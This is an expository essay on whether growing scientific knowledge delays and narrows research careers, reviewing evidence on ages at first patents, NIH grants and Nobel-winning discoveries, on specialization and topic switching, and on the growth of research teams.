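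The count from the start of the doctoral program would be the best of the three, but the survey has collected it only since 2014. It has barely changed since then, from 5.7 years to 5.6. Even this count doesn't measure only learning, since doctoral students also do original research during those years and some publish it.

Mathematicians' age at their first article in a top journal rose over a period in which the US doctorate first lengthened and then shortened again. The journals' authors come from many countries, so they are not the same group as US doctoral students. But if the pattern holds for Americans, most of what now delays a mathematician's first major article happens after the doctorate.

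### First grants

Biomedicine has the most striking delay. The R01 is the standard grant to project leaders from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. A scientist's first R01, or an equivalent grant, usually means she can run her own laboratory.

In 1970, researchers with PhDs received their first NIH grant as project leaders at an average age of 34.3. By 2004 the average was 41.7, according to NIH data cited in *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008). For physicians the average rose from 36.7 to 43.3. Different projections at the time put the age of new project leaders at 48.2 or even 54.3 by 2016.

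NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* reports a median age at first award of 42 or 43 in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, after substantial increases through the 1990s and 2000s. The mean for PhDs was between 42.1 and 42.7. If these figures count the same grants as the earlier figures for 1970 to 2004, PhDs' average age rose by more than seven years in that earlier period and by less than one year in the two decades after it.

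Biomedical knowledge kept growing after 2004, so the plateau in the age at first grant is hard to explain if the earlier rise, from 34 to 42, directly measured the burden of knowledge. One possible explanation is that researchers have since coped by narrowing their fields. A simpler one is that the age depends heavily on whom NIH decides to fund, and NIH describes support for early-career researchers as a priority. But if policy can hold the age down, policy and competition may also have pushed it up, in which case the rise is not good evidence of how much there is to learn.

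### Learning or waiting

A rough calculation suggests that more than five years of the biomedical delay arose after the doctorate. PhDs were 7.4 years older at their first grant in 2004 than in 1970. The time from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in the biological sciences rose by 1.8 years between 1974 and its peak in 1994, when many of the scientists who won their first grants in 2004 were students.

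Part of this delay came before scientists found permanent jobs. The average age of newly appointed medical school professors rose from 34–36 in 1980 to between 37.5 and 40 in 2004, depending on their degrees. Once hired, they still had to win a grant, which PhDs typically did at nearly 42.

Many scientists spend the years between doctorate and professorship in postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs, usually in someone else's laboratory. A 1998 report that Jones cites found that these posts had become steadily more common in the life sciences since the 1960s, and he counts this as evidence of longer training. Postdoctoral posts do often involve learning. A geneticist, for example, may join a laboratory to master a new kind of microscope. But she may then stay for four more years because no university has offered her a job.

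Scientists can start later because they wait longer for jobs, even if they have no more to learn. Suppose a field has 100 new professorships a year and each year trains 120 people who want one, none of whom gives up. After ten years, 200 people are in the queue, and a newcomer waits about two years. If the field then trains only 100 people a year, the wait stays at two years. The age at first appointment has risen and leveled off, much as the age at first NIH grant did.

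The geneticist's age at her first grant doesn't show how much of the delay she spent learning and how much she spent waiting for a job or grant, because both periods end when she gets it. Her publications would help distinguish the two. If she is already writing papers as first author that other scientists build on, she has reached the knowledge frontier, whatever her job title. A sudden expansion in hiring would help more, because scientists who were only waiting would get jobs and grants at younger ages, while those who still had more to learn would not be ready to take advantage of it.

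NIH makes about a dozen DP5 awards a year, which let young scientists skip the usual postdoctoral post and start independent research. In each of the last five years, the median age of recipients was between 33 and 36, compared with 43 for recipients of a first R01. Evidently, at least a few people are ready for independence nearly a decade before most of their colleagues get it. But NIH picks them because they are exceptional, so we can't infer much from them about the typical postdoctoral researcher.

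Evidence from Quebec suggests that researchers keep learning for many years after they start publishing. Gingras and colleagues studied 6,388 professors and university researchers in Quebec who had published between 2000 and 2007. Between the ages of 28 and 40, older researchers published considerably more than younger ones and cited more recent work. After 40, the older the researchers were, the older the work they cited. The study suggests that researchers first build up a basic set of references and add the newest papers to it, then follow new work less actively from around 40.

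If that is right, many scientists are still catching up with their fields in their thirties, so not all the years before a first grant are spent just waiting for one. They are also publishing more each year, so those years are not just training either. However, the study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following individuals, and its younger professors had won their jobs in a more competitive market than their older colleagues had.

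Waiting for a permanent post affects the age at first article or patent less than the age at first grant, because researchers can publish and patent without such a post. The rise in mathematicians' starting ages is therefore harder to blame on a shortage of jobs than the rise in biomedicine. Jones (2008) also reports in *Age and Great Invention* that the low early output of great innovators is closely related to their age at the PhD, which suggests that training matters more than waiting for jobs. The evidence for longer learning is thus strongest where the measured delay is fairly small, between half a year and a year per decade. It is weaker in biomedicine, where people start much later than they used to, because waiting distorts the age at first grant most.

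### How patenting changes over a life

How much is lost to a late start depends on what people would have done in the missing years. Kaltenberg and colleagues found that inventors' annual patenting rises with age, peaking in the early 40s for men and slightly earlier for women. At the peak, the average man in their data has about one patent every four years and the average woman about one every six. Both continue to patent into old age, at lower rates.

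This curve could be misleading if weaker inventors dropped out early. To check, the researchers compared inventors with themselves at other ages and found almost the same curve, so the decline after the early 40s seems to happen within individual careers.

Patents also change as their inventors age. Among patents with a single inventor, those a person files in their early 20s receive about 50 percent more citations than those the same person files at 41. Patents filed in the late 50s receive about half as many as those filed at 41. Older inventors cite a larger number of earlier patents, from a wider range of technologies. Kaltenberg and colleagues connect this with psychologists' distinction between fluid ability, the capacity to process new information quickly, which declines during adulthood, and crystallized ability, which comes from experience and grows. The link is plausible, but the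 researchers inferred it from patents without testing the inventors' abilities, and patent examiners add roughly half of all citations.

Taken at face value, these results mean that an inventor who starts at 30 instead of 25 loses some of the years in which she would have produced the fewest patents but the most influential ones. A simple count of lost patents would then understate the loss.

But the curves follow age, which is correlated with the time since a person finished training. A 25-year-old's patents may attract more citations because she is young, or because she has just learned the latest techniques. If the cause is her youth, five more years of education take up some of her best years. If it is her recent training, she might do equally influential work at 30, just after a longer education, and reach her peak rate of patenting in her late 40s.

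## The age at which great discoveries are made

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones estimates that great innovators became active about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, while their output declined in middle age much as before. The later start therefore seems to have shortened the period in which they were at their best.

Jones studied 544 winners of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and 286 inventors listed in two almanacs of technology. In both groups, the average age at the time of the achievement was about 39. Only 7 percent had made their breakthrough by age 26, as Einstein and Dirac did. The average age rose by five or six years per century, or by about eight after Jones adjusted for changes in the mix of fields and countries of birth.

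### A later start or an older population

An aging population can raise the average age of great discoverers, as it may have done for US inventors, even if nobody starts later. To separate this effect from a later start, Jones wrote the probability that a given discovery came from someone of age *a* as

P(a) = p(a) × x(a) / Σ p(i) × x(i)

where p(a) is the share of the population aged *a*, x(a) is the average potential of people that age to make a great discovery, and the sum runs over every age *i*. Census records give p, and the ages of known discoverers show how often each age group succeeded, so Jones could estimate x.

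He then split x into two curves. The first is the share of people who have begun active research by a given age, which rises from 0 to 1. The second is how productive people are once they have begun, which falls later in life. Longer training would shift the first curve to the right, while better health in old age or a greater reward for experience would shift the second.

Jones fitted the model mainly to 294 innovators born in the United States, where the census gave him good data on ages. The average age at which people became active innovators rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, while the age at which their productivity declined hardly changed. The most productive age therefore rose from about 30 to nearly 40. The later start explains roughly five years of the eight-year rise in the average age at great achievement, and the aging population explains the other three.

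The estimated eight-year delay has a standard error of about three years, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to 14 years. Jones's estimate for innovators of all nationalities is 5.3 years. When he also let the steepness of the curves change over time, the results for later life became too imprecise to rule out several extra productive years.

### How much a shorter career costs

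Jones calculates that starting eight years later reduced a great innovator's lifetime potential by 30 percent over the century. The loss is this large because productivity declines with age, so the years at the end of a career count for less. In the version of the model that uses the ages of American scientists and engineers, a career beginning at 23 is equivalent to about 27 years at full productivity, and one beginning at 31 to a little over 19.

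The 30 percent figure depends on the assumption that a trained 45-year-old in 2000 had the same potential as one in 1900. The model compares age groups at a given time, so it cannot detect a change that affects all of them equally. The loss was less than 30 percent if longer training made people better researchers, but it may have been greater if they also had to narrow their fields.

Jones compares this loss with a much broader decline. Between 1900 and 2000, the number of knowledge-producing workers in the United States grew about 19-fold while productivity grew about sixfold, so the average worker contributed about 32 percent as much to productivity growth. Jones attributes nearly half of this 68 percent decline to the later start, because the later start accounts for a 30 percent loss. But the effects of separate causes multiply, so if the later start left 70 percent of the original output,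 other causes must have cut what remained to 45 percent of its size (0.7 × 0.45 ≈ 0.32). Calculated this way, the later start's share of the decline is closer to a third than a half.

### Whether training caused the delay

Laureates' age at their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by about four years per century, half the estimated delay in becoming active. Postdoctoral study and learning on the job might account for the rest, but so might waiting for a position.

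Jones used the world wars to test whether training affects the age of discovery. Some future laureates had finished their first degree but not their doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They were about two years older than other laureates when they received their doctorates. The 66 whose training was interrupted by the Second World War were also two to three years older when they made their great discoveries. The First World War had little effect on the age of discovery, but only ten laureates were at this stage when it began.

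The laureates whose studies were interrupted by war made their discoveries later, apparently because they had to make up the training they had missed. If scientific talent simply matured at a certain age, the interruption would not have delayed them. But war also closed laboratories and scattered colleagues, so lost training may not explain the whole delay. And this evidence shows only that great scientists need training, which would be true even if the amount they needed had never changed.

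A rival explanation is that research became more expensive, so young scientists had to spend longer building the reputation needed to win grants. Jones answers that laureates in economics also grew older, although they rarely needed large grants. But economics also fits his own account poorly. *Creative Careers*, a study of economics laureates, finds that many of them were at their most creative well before 30. Three others, Maurice Allais, Ronald Coase and Richard Stone, received their doctorates at 38, 41 and 44, after years of successful research, so the doctorate did not mark the end of their training.

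### Physicists in the quantum revolution

If accumulated knowledge delays discovery, scientists should make discoveries younger when a new theory makes much of the old knowledge unnecessary. Physics in the early twentieth century is the best-known case. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) determined when 525 Nobel laureates in three fields did their prize-winning work. The table gives their average ages at the time.

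| Field | Work before 1905 | Work after 1985 | Increase | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 37.2 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 | 39.9 |

The three increases average about ten years. Later summaries, such as *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* (Heinze, Jappe and Pithan, 2019), repeat this figure. Physicists had the largest increase but the lowest average age for the whole period, because their average age fell before it rose.

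The share of Nobel laureates in physics who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923. The share who did it by 40 peaked at 78 percent in 1934 and had fallen to 19 percent by 2000. Both peaks came during or soon after the development of quantum mechanics, which historians often date from 1900 to 1927. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he developed his version of the theory in 1925, and Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26.

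Two years before his breakthrough, Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Jones and Weinberg take this as a sign that training in the older physics had become less important. They looked for wider evidence in the references of the 100 most-cited papers published each year. Compared with papers in other sciences, leading physics papers drew increasingly on recent work until about 1935, and then the trend reversed. Individual physicists also shifted toward newer references during their careers, so the change did not come only from young people entering the field.

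A rapidly growing literature would also make references younger, because more of the papers available to cite would be new. But laureates' education followed a similar course. The share of physics laureates who had a doctorate by the age of 25 rose, then fell almost to zero by the end of the century.

Older knowledge might have become unnecessary, or it might have become a handicap, and Bruce Weinberg has suggested both. In a 2011 article from the Kellogg School of Management, he said the citations implied that older scientists "didn't have any advantage". In Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*, he suggested that young physicists may have done better partly because they had never learned the older theories. Strictly, only the first explanation describes a lighter burden of knowledge, because the second would favor newcomers even if the old physics had taken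 no time to learn.

The balance between theory and experiment in physics also changed, but this can explain only a small part of the change in ages. Theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they made their great discoveries, perhaps because abstract reasoning depends less on accumulated experience. Theoretical work peaked at 46 percent of prize-winning physics in 1933. Even if that share had then fallen to zero, the average age would have risen by only about two years. Jones and Weinberg also found that the age of discovery first fell and then rose within each group.

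Later doctorates do not explain much more. Laureates who received their highest degree a year later made their great discovery only 0.3 years later on average, so a four-year rise in the age at the degree predicts a delay of little more than a year. The doctorate is a poor marker of when training ends, which probably makes this link look weaker than it is. Still, the two factors leave most of the rise in physicists' ages unexplained, and Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified its causes.

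The quantum case nevertheless supports the burden hypothesis better than a steady rise in ages would. Population aging and the growing cost of research might explain why scientists' ages at discovery rose over the century, but they do not readily explain why physicists' ages first fell. The fall was brief, and ages rose again once quantum mechanics was established and physicists began to build on it.

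It is also only one case. Molecular biology transformed the life sciences after the 1950s, yet medicine laureates show no comparable dip in age. This may be because molecular biology gave biologists a great deal more to learn but made little of their existing knowledge useless.

### Why biomedical laureates look different

*The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) appears to contradict the long rise in laureates' ages. It covers the 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes in medicine, or in chemistry for biomedical work, between 1980 and 2010. Their average age when they published their groundbreaking research was 41, with no significant trend over the 30 years (p = 0.42).

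The short period explains much of the disagreement. The 7.4-year increase in medicine took about a century, or about two or three years over three decades. Laureates' ages vary widely, with a standard deviation of about eight years in medicine, so an estimate of the rise over 30 years based on 96 people would have a standard error of nearly three years. A real increase at the century's average rate would usually have gone undetected.

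Matthews and colleagues also sorted the laureates by the year of the prize, whereas Jones and Weinberg sorted them by the year of the work. Winners typically wait about two decades for the prize, so prizes from 1980 to 2010 were mostly for research from the 1960s to the 1980s. Matthews and colleagues therefore included little of the recent work for which Jones and Weinberg report the highest ages.

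But medicine may be different. The share of medicine laureates who did their prizewinning work before 30 fell almost to zero, as in the other fields, but Jones and Weinberg found no substantial trend in the share who did it before 40. In *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards*, Akst reports a separate comparison by Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor of 79 medicine laureates from 1950–1982 with 75 from 1983–2015. The later group were 7.6 years older when they won, but had done the work at about the same age. The evidence for a long-term rise in the age of discovery is therefore good in physics and chemistry and fairly weak in medicine.

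This is surprising because the age at which biomedical scientists received their first grant rose so sharply. A possible explanation is that, at least for exceptional scientists, the first grant can come long after they have reached the frontier of their field. Matthews and colleagues found that 57 percent of the laureates were younger when they first published their prize-winning research than the average scientist receiving a first NIH grant. Carol Greider, for example, was about 24 and a graduate student working on a grant held by her adviser, Elizabeth Blackburn. Of the 45 American laureates whose funding the researchers could trace, 16 had no NIH grant of their own for the early work, and seven of those 16 worked on someone else's grant.

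### How prizes distort the ages

The Nobel committees do not give prizes to the dead, and they now take longer to recognize discoveries. According to *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014), 61 percent of physics prizes before 1940 came within ten years of the discovery, compared with about 15 percent after 1985. Someone who makes a great discovery at 65 may not live long enough to win. Oswald Avery did his work on DNA late in life and, according to American Heritage, died while others still doubted it.

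Data on laureates understate the age at which great discoveries are made. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, found that prize-winning papers tend to come early in a laureate's sequence of publications. When they excluded those papers, each laureate's most influential remaining papers were equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. Early discoveries seem to win more often partly because the scientists who make them have more years left in which to receive the prize.

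The same delay between discovery and prize can create a false trend in laureates' age at discovery. Suppose that in every period two scientists make great discoveries at 35 and two at 65. One of each pair would win after 10 years and the other after 30, but everyone dies at 85. Both younger scientists eventually win, but one of the older ones dies first, so the laureates' average age at discovery is 45. After only 20 years, one younger and one older scientist have won, and the average is 50. Recent discoverers will therefore seem five years older than earlier ones, although the ages at which scientists make great discoveries have not changed.

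Jones and Weinberg's last period may be skewed toward older scientists, since their data ended in 2008 and many discoveries made after 1985 had not yet won a Nobel Prize. The prizes began in 1901, so a scientist who made a discovery in the 1880s had to live until then to be eligible, which favored the young in the first period. Both distortions would exaggerate the increase in age between the two periods.

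Grouping laureates by the date of the prize gives smaller increases. Bjørk (2019), in *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, averaged each recent laureate's age over all the papers the Nobel Foundation cited as background to the prize. For physics prizes since 1995, the average was 42.0, far below the 50.3 that Jones and Weinberg give for physics done after 1985. Between an earlier study by Manniche and Falk of prizes from 1901 to 1950, which Bjørk quotes, and his own, the average rose from 35.4 to 42.0 in physics, from 38.3 to 46.5 in chemistry and from 41.9 to 45.1 in medicine. The two studies dated the work differently, but the order of the fields is plausible, and the average increase of six years is close to Jones's basic estimate.

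The almanac inventors are the best evidence that the prize rules don't fully explain the rise in age. Inventors don't have to be alive to appear in a history of technology, yet their average age rose at nearly the same rate as the laureates'.

A discovery can also be hard to date when the work takes decades and involves many people. AARP (2017) points out that the winners of that year's physics prize were 75, 79 and 83 when their project detected gravitational waves. One of them, Rainer Weiss, had worked out a design for such a detector in the early 1970s, when he was about 40. He counts as a young or an old discoverer depending on which achievement one dates. As teams grow, prize committees may also honor more leaders of long projects, who tend to be older than the people they lead.

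Even perfect dates would describe only laureates, who are a tiny and unusual group. Li and colleagues found that in the first five years of their careers, future laureates published highly cited papers at more than six times the rate of a comparison group of scientists. They may reach the frontier faster than their colleagues, or may have better teachers. Still, the trend among laureates is similar to the rise Jones found in ordinary inventors' age at first patent.

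The age at which ordinary inventors start seems to have stopped rising or begun to fall after about 2000. Prize data cannot yet show whether great discoverers are also starting younger, because recent winners have waited about 25 years for recognition. With the same delay, a scientist who made a great discovery in 2020 would not become a laureate until about 2045.

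## Whether researchers have become more specialized

If the burden of knowledge kept growing after inventors' starting age stopped rising, researchers must have coped in some other way, perhaps by narrowing their fields. Jones found that inventors became more specialized in the last quarter of the twentieth century. For scientists, the answer depends on the measure. Some studies show them narrowing their fields, while others show them switching topics more often than earlier generations did.

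### Changes of field between patents

Jones inferred this narrowing from how rarely an inventor's next patent fell in a different field of technology. This measure records what inventors did, so nobody has to judge what they knew. But it misses narrowing within a field. Suppose chemists used to work on every kind of industrial coating, and a chemist today works only on coatings for ships' hulls. If all coatings count as one field, she looks no more specialized than her predecessors, because none of them ever changes field.

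Other features of patent data could exaggerate the trend. An inventor who files again after six months is more likely to still be working on the same project than one who files again after six years, so a fair comparison has to allow for the time between patents. Large companies may also keep an engineer on one product line because it provides enough work to fill her career.

The example of the large company suggests a more general rival explanation. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labor, and the same may be true of research. In a country with ten heart researchers, each has to cover much of the subject, but if there are 1,000, one of them can spend her career on a single valve, even if there is no more to learn about the heart than before. Growth in the number of researchers could therefore make careers narrower without any increase in the burden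 of knowledge. But this growth would not explain why inventors in deeper fields specialize more, unless those fields also have more people in them.

### How concentrated a scientist's topics are

Articles reveal more than patents about what their authors work on. De Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, used Medical Subject Headings, the standard terms that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine assign to biomedical articles. For each heading on a researcher's papers, they calculated

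R = (n / p) / (N / P)

where n is the number of her papers with that heading over three years, p is the total number of her papers in those years, and N and P are the corresponding numbers for PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. If half of her papers concern a protein that appears in one in 1,000 papers generally, R is 500. To allow for chance, they divided the amount by which R exceeds 1 by its standard error. Each heading then has a score, and the researcher's specialization is the 90th percentile of her scores.

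The allowance for chance makes prolific researchers look more specialized than others with the same mix of topics. In this example, the protein scores about 1.8 if it appears in five of her ten papers, but about 4.1 if it appears in 25 of 50. It therefore matters that de Rassenfosse and colleagues controlled for the number of papers.

A specialist in this sense may work across several disciplines. The study gives the example of a researcher whose papers nearly all combine Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology and drug discovery. She counts as very specialized because the same few headings recur in her papers. But she has had to learn parts of three fields, and may have trained for longer than someone who counts as a generalist for writing about many unrelated topics in one field. The measure shows how focused her output is, which is only loosely related to how much she had to learn.

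Nee and colleagues instead measured breadth by the distance between topics. The distance is 1/3 if two topics belong to the same subfield, 2/3 if they share only a broader field, and 1 if they belong to different fields. An author's breadth is the average distance between two topics drawn at random from her recent work. An author who divides her work equally between two topics scores 1/6 if they share a subfield and 1/2 if they belong to different fields.

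By this measure, the breadth of established authors' work showed no clear change up to 2022. In 2023–2025, it was 0.0327 higher than in 2010–2014 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0044 to 0.0610). Scientists may have begun to work more broadly, but the result depends on which papers one counts. This estimate uses each author's papers from the previous five years. When Nee and colleagues used each author's last ten papers instead, the increase was only 0.0171 and was consistent with no change.

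A third measure covers whole careers. Lin and colleagues counted the fields, F, that a scientist had entered after publishing N papers, and found that F grows roughly in proportion to N raised to a power, β. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, while the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23. At those rates, publishing ten times as many papers would take Simon into about five times as many fields, and Abbiendi into fewer than twice as many. Unlike a simple count of fields, β does not automatically rise as a career gets longer. By this measure, the share of generalists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines studied.

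### Why scientists seem to switch topics more often

Two other studies appear to show the opposite. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, linked each scientist's papers by their shared references and treated each large cluster of linked papers as a topic. The number of topics per scientist varied little, but recent researchers switched between their topics more often than earlier ones.

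A scientist can switch topics more often without covering more of them. Suppose two scientists each write four papers on topic A and four on topic B. One finishes with A before starting on B, so she switches once. The other alternates and switches seven times, but both know the same two topics. More switching may just mean that scientists now run several projects at once.

Jones counted moves between fields of technology, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted moves between clusters of papers within one person's work, and those clusters could both fall within a small part of one field. People could therefore change fields less often while switching more often between topics inside them.

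*Quantifying the diaspora of knowledge in the last century* (2016) maps the movement of authors between topics in 1910, 1960 and 2010. In 1910, authors contributed little outside their own areas, while by 2010 their movements linked almost every area of knowledge. But the map connects two topics if even one author moved from one to the other within five years. Because there were far more authors in 2010, the number of links could have grown even if each author was no more likely to move than before. If one author in 1,000 makes a particular move, a topic with 100 authors has about a 10 percent chance of showing the link, and a topic with 10,000 authors is almost certain to show it.

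Even researchers who do switch topics may rely more on a colleague's knowledge than on their own. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024) found in *Collaboration and topic switches in science* that scholars with more previous collaborators were more likely to start work on a new topic. A statistician who joins a cancer study and then a malaria study appears to change subject twice, but she may have done the same kind of statistics in both and left the biology to her coauthors.

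These objections mainly weaken the evidence that scientists have become broader. That evidence consists mostly of counts of movement between research areas, which would rise if people collaborated more and worked on more projects at once. Those changes would not explain the evidence of narrowing, which comes from Jones's patents and from whole careers. The case that researchers specialized over the twentieth century is therefore fairly good, although it does not show that they did so because they had more to learn. For the years since 2010, the most direct evidence comes from Nee and colleagues, who found no narrowing among established scientists.

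### What specialists gain

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied whether specialization benefits researchers. They followed 29,197 biomedical researchers who had first published in 1975 or later and had at least 100 publications by 2009. They divided each career into three-year periods and compared each researcher's periods with one another, so lasting differences in talent between researchers could not explain the results.

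Researchers who were one standard deviation more specialized received about 25 percent more citations per paper. The gain was as large as 75 percent early in a career, remained well above 10 percent in mid-career, and disappeared 25 to 35 years after the first publication. Researchers who published relatively few papers gained more than prolific ones.

The gains may be larger than reported. De Rassenfosse and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of citations and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. If they used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, a coefficient of 0.257 means about 29 percent more citations, and one of 0.75 means more than twice as many.

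Nee and colleagues found something similar outside biomedicine. They measured an author's depth by her recent work in a paper's subfield. One standard deviation more depth was associated with an 8.2 percent increase in 1 + c, where c is the paper's citation rate relative to the average for its subfield, year and type. The percentage increase in c itself is larger. For a paper cited at half the average rate, c would rise from 0.5 to about 0.62, or by nearly a quarter. One standard deviation more breadth was associated with an increase in 1 + c of only 1.8 percent, which could have been due to chance.

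These results don't fit the simplest version of Jones's model, in which breadth makes each year of work more valuable and people narrow only to save time on training. Under that model, narrower researchers should produce less valuable papers. The mismatch may arise because the model assumes people reach the frontier in everything they cover. A researcher who covers too many topics may fall short of the frontier in all of them and write worse papers as a result. Citations may also be a poor measure of value.

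A reward for specializing also gives researchers a reason to narrow their work, however much knowledge has accumulated. De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared periods within the same careers rather than different generations, so their results do not show that researchers specialize more than their predecessors did.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty" in *Nature* in 2025, finding that research has less impact the further scientists move from their earlier work. Jones co-wrote an earlier version of the study. The penalty is what one would expect if newcomers to a field have to learn what its established researchers already know.

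De Rassenfosse and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. They compared the headings on each researcher's papers with those from her previous three-year period, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the mix of headings stays the same and 0 if no heading recurs. For example, a researcher might write three papers on sleep and four on memory, then four on memory and three on pain. The similarity between the two periods is

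(3 × 0 + 4 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.64

where each 5 is the length of one period's list of counts, √(3² + 4²). By their estimate, her papers in the second period would receive about 16 percent more citations than if she had kept exactly the same mix. In this sample, larger changes of direction were followed by higher impact.

Researchers can both specialize and change direction, for example by concentrating on memory for three years and then on pain for the next three. The gain from changing direction is harder to reconcile with the pivot penalty. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that a sudden change harms the next paper, while a gradual one helps over several years. They do not claim that the change itself caused the higher impact, since researchers may move toward topics that are about to attract attention.

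Their sample probably matters too, because among people who stay in science for decades, the changes of direction we can observe are disproportionately the ones that worked. A scientist whose change of direction failed may have lost her funding long before her 100th paper, and so be missing from the data. The results were almost the same for 22,577 researchers with 75 to 99 papers, but they were successful too.

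The pivot penalty also has measurement problems. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, commissioned reviews of the study. One of them, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the study's data and broad applicability but says it underexplored the benefits of pivoting. The review also raises the timing of rewards, changes in journals' preferences, and the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis. Timing could matter a great deal. If a researcher does her best work five years after entering a field, the impact of her first papers there will reflect the disadvantages of the move but not this later benefit.

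### Changing fields before a research career begins

Established scientists who change fields leave behind their reputation and contacts as well as their expertise, so a penalty for moving could come from losing any of the three. New doctoral students have much less to leave behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large US public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from her last degree.

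Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between an applicant's old and new fields by comparing the words in about ten million abstracts. After they controlled for grades, test scores and other characteristics, an average change of field slightly lowered the chance of admission, by 0.80 percentage points. The university admitted 15 percent of applicants, so this was a relative fall of 5.3 percent. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

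Students who changed fields also took longer to finish. Those who had made a change of average size were 10.7 percent less likely than other students to graduate at any given point in their studies. They published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. They were also no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited students in their programs.

The slower graduation of students who change fields supports the idea that knowledge takes time to acquire, because a student who arrives without the usual coursework has to make it up. But these students may differ in other ways. Xiang and colleagues mention that a taste for novelty could lead someone both to switch fields and to leave a program early. Their data covered only students admitted to one university.

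In a simple comparison of applicants to the same program in the same year, those who made smaller changes of field were 1.43 percentage points less likely to be admitted than those who stayed in their field, and those who made larger changes were 1.17 points less likely. If missing knowledge caused this penalty, it should have been greater for the larger changes. However, the distance between fields is a poor guide to how much a student has to learn. The most common change near the middle of the range was from physics to astronomy, and a physicist already knows much of the mathematics that an astronomer needs.

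### Costly knowledge or familiar members

De Rassenfosse and colleagues offer two explanations for the rewards of specialization. One is the burden of knowledge, since a researcher who studies a narrower field can reach its frontier and advance it. The other comes from the sociology of science, which describes the members of a specialty as an "invisible college" who know one another's work. A specialist becomes better known within her college, so its members cite her more, even if her papers are no better than a generalist's.

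Both explanations could account for why specializing is rewarded more early in a career. A young researcher has had time to reach the frontier in only one small area. She also has no reputation yet, and can build one fastest in a small community. Data on who cites specialists would help separate the two explanations, because a gain that comes mainly from familiarity should show up as extra citations from researchers in the same area, while better work should also be cited more by outsiders.

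Letters of recommendation are another way to compare the explanations. An average change of field lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points for applicants without a recommender from the field they wanted to enter, but by only about 0.3 points for those with one. A letter from the new field therefore seems to remove about three-quarters of the penalty. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on Xiang and colleagues' main measure of a change of field, but it was on their other two.

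Committees might respond this way if they cared only about connections, since a letter adds nothing to what the applicant knows. They might also do so if they cared only about preparation, because an applicant usually gets a letter by taking the professor's course or working in the professor's laboratory, and she learns something of the field there. The committee may therefore take the letter as evidence that she already has some of the knowledge it feared she lacked. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare applicants with equal experience in the new field, only some of whom had a letter from a professor in that field.

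On average, the outsiders who were admitted did no better than their classmates in publications or citations, and they took longer to graduate. If committees had turned away well-prepared applicants merely because they were outsiders, those who got in would have had to be unusually good and should have done better than their classmates. Some rejections could still have been unfair, but the results suggest that the committees' doubts about preparation had some basis.

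Specialists' work can lose impact when their knowledge becomes less valuable, as happened during the rise of deep learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors at recognizing images than earlier systems, and machine learning researchers soon moved away from older statistical methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published in the field's leading venues during the previous decade. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers, but their work had less impact after 2012. Scientists who had been successful before, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly.

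Familiar members of the community who stayed with their topics lost influence, so influence evidently depended on the value of what they knew and not only on their familiarity. Familiarity may still have played some part, because supporters of deep learning founded their own conference in 2013, and scientists who changed topics were joining a new community as well as learning a new method.

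## Why research teams have grown

Research teams grew in almost every field over the twentieth century. This is what we would expect if researchers had specialized more narrowly, because specialists need partners for broad projects. But expensive equipment, cheap telephone calls and the way universities reward publications could also have enlarged teams, even if researchers had no more to learn than before.

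### Team sizes since 1955

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi counted how many authors each of 19.9 million articles had. *Understanding life together* (Vermeulen, Parker and Penders, 2013) cites their main result, that teams grew in 99.4 percent of the subfields of science and engineering between 1955 and 2000. The only exception among the 171 subfields was marine engineering. The average number of authors per paper in these fields rose from 1.9 to 3.5. In the social sciences, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5 to 51.5 percent over the period studied. In the arts and humanities, more than 90 percent of papers still had a single author at the end of it.

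Research teams have kept growing. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the average number of authors per publication rose from four in 1991 to around eight in 2024, while the median rose from three to five. The average rose faster partly because a few collaborations are very large. In the six fields that Nee and colleagues sampled, the share of papers with more than 20 authors rose from 0.41 percent in 2010–2014 to 0.97 percent in 2023–2025.

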